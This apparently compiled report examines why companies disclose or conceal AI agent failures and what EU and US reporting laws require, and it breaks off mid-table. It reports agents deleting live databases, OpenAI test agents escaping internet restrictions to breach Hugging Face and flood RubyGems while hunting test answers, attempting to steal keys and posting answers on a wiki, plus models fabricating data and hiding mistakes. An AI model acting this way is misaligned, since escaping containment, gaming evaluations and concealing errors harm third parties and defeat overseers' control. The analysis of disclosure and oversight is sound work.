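# Why firms disclose or hide AI agent failures, and what incident reporting laws require

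## What an agent failure is and who learns of it first

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, process documents and place orders. Sometimes an agent does something harmful or unauthorised. The business that runs it usually finds out before anyone else and often has something to lose by telling others. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require companies to report only some of these events to a public authority.

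### Agents and the parties around them

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a system that plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and then repeats these steps. A language model does the planning. Other software turns the model's output into actions and connects it to tools such as a browser, a database or a payment account. Different companies may supply these pieces, which matters when someone has to work out why an agent failed.

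Lawmakers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not define one. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), legislators chose a broad, technology-neutral definition of an AI system so that they would not have to keep updating it. The European Commission writes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that public use of the term "agent" is inconsistent, but that there is broad agreement that an agent, at minimum, takes in information from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment.

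In an invented example, a European online retailer runs a purchasing agent built on a vendor's model. One night the agent deletes 30,000 customer orders and pays €400,000 to the wrong suppliers. Staff find out in the morning, but no customer knows why orders are missing.

| Party | Who it is | In the invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The company that trains the underlying AI model | The vendor |
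| Provider | In EU law, whoever places an AI system or model on the market under its own name | The vendor, for the model; for the agent, its seller or possibly the retailer |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses an AI agent in its own work or service | The retailer |
| User | A person who gives the agent tasks or works alongside it | The retailer's purchasing staff |
| Outside third party | Anyone the agent affects who neither runs nor uses it | Customers and suppliers |

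A company can be both provider and deployer, according to *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, a summary of European Commission guidance by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If the retailer's own engineers built the agent around the vendor's model and deployed it under the retailer's name, the retailer may well count as both. If the retailer bought a finished agent, the seller is the provider. This second case is realistic, since Reid and colleagues describe a growing trade in ready-made agents for organisations without in-house expertise. Reporting duties attach to particular roles, so the company that saw the failure may not be the one that has to report it.

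Outside third parties are in the weakest position to learn of a failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly documented incidents. In those where the agent worked most independently, the people harmed often had no contact with it. The retailer's customers are in that position, since they were shopping and most of them don't know the agent exists.

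### Failures, near misses and reportable incidents

An agent failure is any event in which an agent does something harmful or unauthorised, whether or not a law makes it reportable. A near miss is an agent failure that someone or something stopped, or that happened to cause no harm. The night would have been a near miss if the retailer's bank had held the payments and staff had restored the orders from a backup before anyone looked for them.

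The word "incident" has a less settled meaning, because each body that collects incidents defines it differently. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reserve it for events that directly or indirectly cause harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses but exclude hazards, meaning flaws in a system that have not yet led to any event. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "incident" where harm occurred and "hazard" where harm was plausible, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Under the OECD's definitions, a near miss would therefore count as a hazard.

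The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that anyone can submit to, has a stricter rule. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to record a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A bank that froze the retailer's payments would qualify, but a spending limit inside the agent's software usually would not. The rule keeps the database manageable, but it also excludes events that a safety engineer would want to hear about, in which only the system's last safeguard prevented the damage.

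The category of legally reportable incidents is narrower still. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which it defines by a list of harms, while the laws of California, New York and Illinois use "critical safety incident". Each law has its own reporting trigger, meaning all the conditions a case must meet before a company has to report it. These can include the kind of harm, the kind of system and the company's role, as well as the size of the loss.

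### Telling the public, an authority or those affected

Public disclosure means telling the public about a failure. An incident report goes to a public authority, often in confidence. Notice goes to the people or businesses the failure affected. The three are easy to confuse, and a company can truthfully say it has "reported" a failure that no customer will ever hear about.

The retailer could do one of the three without the others. It could write to its customers, blame a technical error, refund them and never mention an agent. It could file a report with a regulator and publish nothing. It could also post a detailed account on its engineering blog that no authority asked for. A message to thousands of customers seldom stays private, so notifying them comes close to publicly disclosing the event, though not necessarily its cause.

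A duty to report does not determine what the public learns. Wei and Heim treat whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory as a separate design choice from what happens once a report arrives. The receiving body may share the information, publish it, carry out an audit or take regulatory action, or it may do none of these publicly. Ezell and colleagues consider the current ways of turning such private analyses into public accountability inadequate. They suggest publishing some incident data or reporting periodically on trends to oversight bodies.

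### How a failure comes to light

Knowledge of a failure can start from several places:

- The firm itself, through monitoring or, as at the retailer, through staff who arrive in the morning and find the damage.
- A victim. A customer notices a missing order and a supplier notices a missing payment, but neither can see the cause.
- Outside researchers, who can test a product on public sale. They have little chance of finding a fault in an agent that runs only in a retailer's back office.
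- Members of staff who speak up without the firm's approval, at some risk to their jobs.
- The press, usually at second hand, from victims, staff, court papers or the company.
- A regulator, through a report, a complaint or its own investigation.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026 and sorts them by how each event surfaced. Of these, 199 are flaws disclosed responsibly, typically to the vendor, and 86 are research demonstrations. Only 5 of those 285 involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks in the wild, including attempts, or failures with no attacker, and 179 of them involved real harm.

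The retailer's overnight failure involved no attacker. The registry lists 92 such failures over more than four years, and only five of them were harmless. In the other 87, somebody suffered a real consequence. Harmless failures can hardly be that rare, and it is much more likely that firms don't publish the ones they catch in time.

The counts don't support a stronger conclusion than that. Kumar and colleagues warn that they reflect who publishes rather than how often agents fail. For example, a single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main sample. Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest, because their employer sells agent-security products.

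A second reporting route can add a good deal of information even where the first works well. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that others had already submitted.

### The evidence that only firms hold

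The retailer's customer sees only a missing order, but the failure was a long series of events. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) stresses this difference between agents and earlier AI systems. One input and one output may be enough to describe an incident with an older system, while an agent incident involves many reasoning steps, tool calls, and memory reads and writes.

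Ezell and colleagues name three kinds of information that investigators need in order to find the cause. Outsiders usually have little of it.

| Evidence | What it includes | What it could explain about the retailer's night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Instructions to the model, outside data it received, its written reasoning, its actions, time stamps | Which instruction or piece of data came just before the deletions |
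| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, change logs, design and training documents, access to the system itself | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour, and whether investigators can re-run the task |
| Tool information | The tools available, what each one permitted, the credentials involved, errors, the state before and after | How a purchasing agent came to have the power to delete customer orders |

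"The firm" may be two or three firms here. The retailer probably has the order database, the payment records and the list of permissions. The vendor has the model's change history and perhaps a copy of the agent's inputs and outputs. Neither can properly reconstruct what happened that night without the other's records. Even complete logs have limits, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

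The evidence is also kept for only a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. A retailer that waits two months to ask its vendor for records may therefore find none.

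EU law will only partly help. For AI systems in uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, the Act's logging rules require companies to keep logs for at least six months. These rules start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't prescribe specific fields for tool use, memory or the delegation of tasks.

Public accounts of an agent failure often lack the information needed to explain it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have let an attacker obtain confidential data. Researchers found it, Microsoft fixed it, and public advisories described it. When Ezell and colleagues tried to apply their own method to the case, they could offer only tentative causes because the logs, the reasoning records and the details of the repair were not public. Kumar and colleagues had the same problem with 390 of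 their 487 records, for which the public sources contained nothing on how the safeguards had performed.

### What the public databases collect

The AI Incident Database is one of two collections that come up often in discussions of AI incidents. Wang and colleagues counted 1,505 incidents in it on 17 June 2026. Its editors attach source documents to a short record that names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. They prefer primary documents such as regulators' notices, court filings and company disclosures, then independent reporting, and they accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence. Atherton and McGregor describe the contents as "publicly documented allegations", and the editors do not rule on whether every claim is true.

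The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 events that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Between 10 and 30 a day remain after this sorting (the OECD gives both figures). New articles can be added to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate event. This is a problem for tracking corporate failures, because the explanation may come weeks after the damage.

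An OECD entry from July 2026, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, describes models that got out of an internal test and into another company's systems. It has a three-sentence summary written by AI, a paragraph on the classification, a list of articles, and labels for industry, harm, severity and affected parties. It has no logs or system documents.

Both collections rely largely on incidents that someone has already made public. The OECD explains in *AI Incidents*, its overview of the project, that it starts from press reports because companies and others do not disclose many incidents publicly. Wang and colleagues add that failures caught inside organisations, or never noticed, rarely appear. The AI Incident Database also does not record how independently an agent was working or whether anyone could undo what it did.

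Nobody knows how many agent failures are missing from the public record, but self-driving cars allow a rough comparison. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never showed more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, and the two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123). Because the two sources apply different criteria and cover different areas, the gap between them is not an exact count of missing cases. The public record is probably even less complete for agent failures inside a company's own systems, which can happen without the witnesses that a crash on a public street has.

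Neither collection would contain the retailer's failure the morning after it happened. An angry customer's post about a missing order would not get it included, because the post would not connect the loss to an AI system. The retailer's staff know what happened or can find out, and the vendor may have part of the explanation. Everyone else depends on what those two companies choose to disclose or are legally required to disclose.

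## How the agent failures of 2025 and 2026 became public

Most of the well-documented agent failures of 2025 and 2026 became public because someone outside the company involved noticed something wrong. Often that person saw only the damage, and in one case it took four months to establish whose agents had caused it. The fullest evidence concerns OpenAI, whose agents got into other organisations' systems during training and testing. Outsiders know much less about failures at businesses that only use agents.

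### Deployers and tool makers

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had given the agent its tasks and could read its replies, so he saw both the damage and its cause. He had been posting about the project on X and described the deletion there. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised new safeguards.

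The Amazon case became public through a leak. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had played a part in a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because access permissions were too broad, and that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can do damage with permissions that a person should never have given it. But if a company classifies such an event as user error, it has no agent failure to disclose. Without the newspaper's sources, the public would probably never have heard that an agent was involved.

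Users were harmed again in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted their files and entire operational databases without their consent, according to the OECD incidents monitor entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). A company can hardly hide such a loss from the users who suffer it, because they usually know which agent was running and have good reason to complain.

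### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had got past the restrictions on their internet access and were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. The company blamed an autonomous agent system but did not yet know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

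OpenAI did not know either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the next few days from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference:

- **16 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, unaware that its own agents were responsible.
- **19 July:** OpenAI identified an attack by its agents on its own systems and began to investigate.
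- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had used. Hugging Face answered that it had already cancelled them, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two attacks were one incident.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, one day after discovering it, five days after the victim's announcement and ten days after the break-in. The one-day delay is the fairest measure of its willingness to disclose, because the ten-day delay mostly reflects how poorly it was monitoring its agents.

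OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. When agent activity knocked out an internal service on 4 July, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. A company can therefore have evidence of a failure for weeks before anyone there recognises it, and even a generous disclosure policy has no effect until then.

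In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident". It worked with Hugging Face, brought in outside security advisers and told the maker of the flawed software. A spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly.

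OpenAI also let two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than outside investigators of an agent failure normally get. But OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and allowed only a few days on site (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The two cases that embarrassed OpenAI in September had begun in May, well outside that week.

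First accounts of such events are also provisional. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July mentioned limited internal datasets and service credentials, which gave readers the wrong picture of the damage. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how a reconstruction on 27 July added findings about customer content, and a correction on 30 July changed what the company had said about third parties.

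### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is the standard public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May 2026, agents flooded it with more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems stopped new sign-ups for four days and removed over 500 of the packages. A member of its security team immediately announced a major attack, but at the time nobody knew who was behind it (The Hacker News, 2026).

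On 11 September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traced the packages used in the attack to OpenAI. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records and relied on the packages, which anyone could obtain. Hundreds had "oai" in their names. The researchers also found attempts to steal users' access keys, but could not tell whether any had succeeded. Members of the RubyGems community told them that OpenAI had never admitted to the attack.

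OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had used the platform "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*). This is a fair description of what the agents were trying to find, but it omits their attempts to get users' keys and the four days without sign-ups.

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) gives two possible explanations. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Some evidence favours the first. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI was reviewing old agent activity month by month, working backwards from July, so it may not have reached May. Even so, a few outsiders using public files found the attack before OpenAI,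 which held the logs.

The wiki case looks worse for OpenAI, because there is evidence that the company knew about it. On 24 May agents began writing on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They left roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, mostly to share answers to timed tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting the posts. It also reports that on 21 June someone using OpenAI's network began to browse the site as a person would, and that the editing stopped the next day.

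The story became public on 4 September, when Reuters and a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective published it. OpenAI acknowledged it the next day, eleven weeks after the visits from its network. Those visits don't prove that senior staff knew in June, but according to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which did not fully answer the employees' allegation about executives.

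On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI told a regulator about the incident while still keeping it from the public. But US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague in Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

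The wiki report's publication prompted volunteers to start looking within hours for other places where the agents had been, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, Fortune (2026) had reported unauthorised actions on several more websites. One of the volunteers was the first to notice the signs at RubyGems.

### Why OpenAI treated the wiki as research

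OpenAI's explanation was that the wiki case was "misalignment" and not a security incident. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or uses methods its developer did not intend. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE. The company reported such findings in research publications and the safety documents that accompany new models. The Hugging Face breach went to the security team, which had a procedure for such events, and became public a day after OpenAI made the connection.

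This has some merit, since anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents did not have to break in to post there, and no customer data was at risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that OpenAI also objected to the word "hacking".

But misalignment can cause a security breach, so one event can be both. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and has since understood that misaligned strategies drove it. By that reasoning, the wiki and Hugging Face cases had the same kind of cause and differed in how much damage followed. The wiki case still left a moderator with thousands of posts to delete. OpenAI had sorted the two cases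 by department, and the research department had no deadline for telling anyone.

### Notices to 100 organisations

OpenAI's review turned up many more affected organisations, and on 30 September the company said it had notified 100 third parties, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The notices covered cases in which its models had bypassed security controls, might have impaired an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 and points out that a notice does not prove a break-in, because OpenAI also sends one when it cannot tell whether the owner intended some information to be public.

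These notices go to the affected parties, and public disclosure is only partial. OpenAI published anonymised summaries of the types of activity, from which the public knows roughly how many organisations were involved. Names become public when a recipient or a journalist discloses them. One organisation named so far is the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. An OpenAI agent bypassed its restrictions in June while researching public spending on medicines, and the authorities did not learn of it until September. OpenAI's users were also affected. An update on 25 September disclosed 53 instances in which agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites through unlisted links.

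TechSpot reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of records and uses roughly 7,000 advanced AI chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few deployers could afford to search their old records on anything like that scale, and many will have deleted the logs, so some old failures will stay hidden because nobody looks for them.

### Evaluators, Anthropic and Meta

Some failures became public because another organisation was running the test. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases in a statement on 4 August. In one, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, had given models a simulated target whose invented name happened to match a real web domain. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model attacked the real website. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and the affected third parties were notified.

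The other case occurred at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given agents internet access. It detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved one or more models from another developer. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI published the next day. A developer cannot count on keeping a failure quiet once an evaluator knows about it, especially if the evaluator is a public body that publishes its own account.

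After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real-world systems during testing, Axios reported in late August. Infosecurity Magazine had covered Anthropic's first announcement on 31 July under a headline about three breached companies, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Neither Axios nor Muncaster's article in Infosecurity Magazine credits an outsider with finding these cases, so Anthropic and Meta may well have volunteered them. Both companies made their disclosures only after a competitor had, when the admission was less likely to single them out.

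### OpenAI's framework and the White House commitments

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six new cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and place it on one of three tracks:

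| Track | Time to public disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

An OpenAI employee who thinks the company should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. It may also withhold details because of security or legal obligations, or to give someone time to fix a flaw.

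The framework addresses the excuse OpenAI gave for the wiki. It gives misalignment its own route to publication, and OpenAI says it leans towards openness even when a case's significance is uncertain. The six cases fit that description. In one, a model that could not find a company's earnings data made some up. In others, models hid mistakes during training or uploaded files to public hosting services without permission. Most of these cases would have been very hard for an outsider to discover.

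The weak point is the slowest track, which has no deadline. Fried and Sabin report that it will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. The Hugging Face, RubyGems and wiki cases all involved third parties, so OpenAI could have put each of them on this track. The people who most urgently need to know may therefore wait longest for a public account, although OpenAI can still notify them privately. OpenAI also decides which track each case belongs on. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

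The White House commitments do not fill that gap. At the end of September, OpenAI and other developers agreed to a non-binding framework from the Trump administration. Duball reports that they committed to stronger internal oversight and independent audits, but mentions no promise or deadline to disclose incidents. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the companies would still have to make the commitments more specific. Auditors may well find failures that the public has not heard of, but the public will learn about them only if someone publishes the results.

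### Whether firms speak only after outsiders know

The table covers the cases for which the dates are reasonably clear.

| Agent failure | Who found it | When the firm spoke publicly | How the firm described it | Who else heard from the firm or evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit agent deletes a database, July 2025 | The customer | Within days of the customer's posts | An unacceptable product failure | The customer, who already knew |
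| Amazon cloud interruption, December 2025 | Amazon staff; the press made it public | About two months later, after the press report | User error | Not public |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Five days after the victim, one day after making the link | Security incident, later also misalignment | Hugging Face, law enforcement, other authorities, owners of other services |
| German wiki, from May 2026 | A moderator saw the posts; researchers identified OpenAI | One day after the researchers and Reuters | Misalignment | European Commission, date undisclosed |
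| RubyGems, from May 2026 | RubyGems saw the attack; researchers identified OpenAI | Four months after the attack, following the researchers' report | Benign tasks | Not RubyGems, according to the researchers |
| OpenAI model posts to GitHub, disclosed July 2026 | OpenAI | 20 July, with no known outside discovery | Alignment problem | Not public |
| Irregular's test, July 2026 | Irregular | Six days after Irregular told OpenAI | Faulty test environment | Affected third parties |
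| UK institute's test, July 2026 | The institute | One day after the institute told OpenAI | Activity beyond the test's limits | OpenAI |

Firms sometimes disclose agent failures before outsiders know about them, and the GitHub case is the clearest example. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after it escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gave the company credit for volunteering this. OpenAI connected itself to the Hugging Face breach the same day, which slightly weakens the example, but admitting to the smaller escape would have done little to soften that news.

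When an agent has damaged something belonging to an identifiable outsider, the firm has usually spoken publicly after someone else found the damage or published it. The Anthropic and Meta disclosures may be exceptions.

A company that discloses a failure after outsiders do isn't necessarily responding to them. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after learning of it, and could hardly have done so much sooner. In the RubyGems case, it may not have known. Only in the wiki case is there good evidence that people at OpenAI knew for weeks while the company said nothing. One clear case of withholding among OpenAI's three best-known failures justifies much less cynicism than the headlines suggest, though it is also the case in which OpenAI had the most control over what the public learned.

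These cases don't show how often companies disclose failures, because the table cannot include failures that companies have kept hidden. The cases that outsiders uncovered were also unusually easy to trace, because the agents wrote on public websites and many used account or package names that pointed to OpenAI.

A developer's silence is also poor evidence that nothing has happened. In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among leading developers, had disclosed that a model had escaped containment. It warned against assuming that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had nothing to disclose. By late August, Meta had disclosed a case too.

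## Estimating whether a firm gains by staying silent

Outsiders learn little from a company's silence about its AI agents. According to a well-known argument in economics, silence should be revealing, because sensible customers will assume the worst of a seller that keeps quiet. The argument is valid, but only under conditions that agent failures rarely meet. A company may therefore gain by hiding a failure, depending on what it would lose by disclosing it, what it would lose if exposed, and how likely exposure is.

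### The argument that silence should fail

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, which can hold up to 100. The seller may not lie but may leave the box unlabelled. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box marked "at least six" must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

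If this worked for agents, companies whose agents had caused no trouble would say so to win customers. Companies with one small failure would then disclose it, so that nobody assumed they had had a large one. Eventually only the companies with the worst records would stay silent, and everyone would take silence as a sign of a bad record.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best by revealing everything. Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

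Grossman also assumes that buyers know the seller is informed and that anyone can easily check a claim, as they could by weighing a diamond. Checking a retailer's claim that its purchasing agent did no damage last year would require activity logs that outsiders don't have. A retailer with a clean record therefore has trouble proving it, and customers have little reason to suspect a competitor that offers no proof.

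### Why silence often works

Disclosure costs money, even when the news is fairly good. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, modeled this cost in 1983. As Richarson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the higher the fixed cost, the better the news has to be before a firm discloses it. Suppose the retailer's bank had stopped the wrong payments. Disclosing this near miss might win the retailer some credit for honesty, but its engineers and lawyers could spend weeks preparing the account. Many firms with respectable records would keep quiet for that reason, so customers could no longer assume that a silent firm had something terrible to hide.

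Verrecchia later showed that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Early information about an agent failure is usually imprecise, which gives firms more reason to wait.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that firms can stay silent because outsiders may not know whether the managers have any news. This reason matters more for agents. A silent firm may be hiding a failure or have nothing to report, and customers have to allow for both.

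An example with invented numbers shows how much silence can protect a firm. Suppose 100 similar retailers run purchasing agents, five of them have had a serious failure, and all 100 stay silent. Customers would take €2 million of business away from any retailer they knew had failed. If they know only that 5% have failed, they should take about €100,000 from each retailer. A retailer that has had a failure then loses about €100,000 by staying silent and €2 million by disclosing. The other 95 also lose about €100,000 each, although they have had no serious failure. If customers knew that all 100 had failed, each retailer would lose €2 million even if it stayed silent.

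The uncertainty is unusually large for agents. A listed company publishes its earnings on a schedule, so investors notice when a report is missing, but nobody expects a report on agent failures by a particular date. Most jurisdictions have no legal mandates, standard categories or systematic procedures for AI incident reporting, according to *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Customers often don't know that a company runs agents at all. The company itself may not know about a failure, as was the case with OpenAI when it first contacted Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a silent company has missed a failure or is hiding one.

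Many people also read too little into silence, even when they could work out what it means. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender revealed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed.

Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

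A sender can gain by staying silent when the receiver overestimates what is hidden. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the sender earns more when the receiver guesses higher. If senders reveal 3, 4 and 5 and hide 1 and 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2.5 guesses too high, so a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it. If receivers guessed 1.5, that sender would do better to reveal the number, and only the 1s would stay hidden.

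Unlike players in a laboratory, the retailer's customers get almost no feedback. They find out that they misread a company's silence only if the hidden failure later comes out.

### A rule for the firm's decision

A firm that has discovered a failure can compare two costs. D is the cost of disclosing it. K is the cost if the firm hides the failure and it comes out anyway, and p is the chance that it does. A firm that cares only about money stays silent when:

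p × K < D

D includes lost customers, the work of preparing an account of the failure, and any lawsuits that follow. K includes the same kinds of loss plus any extra damage from having hidden the failure. Neither includes losses the firm bears whether or not it discloses, such as the retailer's losses from the missing orders and wrong payments.

Suppose the retailer estimates D at €2 million and K at €5 million. If p is 0.4, silence has an expected cost of 0.4 × €5 million, or €2 million, the same as disclosure. At any lower p, silence has the lower expected cost. At 0.2, for example, it is €1 million, half the cost of disclosure.

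The relevant p is the chance that the failure comes out at any time while exposure would still hurt the firm. A 10% chance each year adds up to about 41% over five years, just enough to favour disclosure. But a manager who expects to leave in two years faces only a 19% chance that the failure comes out before then. The yearly chance probably also falls over time, as logs expire and staff forget or leave.

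A retailer that hides a failure it was legally required to report may also face a fine, F. It pays the fine only if the failure comes out, so it gains by staying silent when p × (K + F) < D. The two choices cost the same when F = D/p − K.

| Chance of exposure (p) | Expected cost of silence without a fine | Fine needed to make silence as costly as disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | €2.5 million | None, since disclosure is already cheaper |
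| 0.4 | €2 million | None, since the costs are already equal |
| 0.2 | €1 million | €5 million |
| 0.1 | €500,000 | €15 million |
| 0.05 | €250,000 | €35 million |

The required fine grows faster than the chance of exposure shrinks. When p falls from 0.2 to 0.05, exposure becomes a quarter as likely, but the fine must be seven times as large. A retailer that could not pay €35 million would have no more reason to fear that fine than a smaller one that would also bankrupt it. Better detection may be more practical than a larger fine, because raising p from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the required fine by €20 million.

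The rule ignores attitudes to risk and assumes that managers want what is best for the firm. Some managers would disclose a failure when p is 0.05 because they think customers deserve to know. Others would hide it when p is 0.6 because they would certainly lose their jobs if they disclosed it, and only might if it were exposed.

### What share prices show about hidden cyberattacks

Cyberattacks offer some evidence on these costs, because researchers can sometimes find out when a firm first knew of one. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) studied 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. It measured each company's share price against the market, starting one trading day before investors learned of the attack.

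| Type of case | Attacks | Price change to day 3 | Price change to day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
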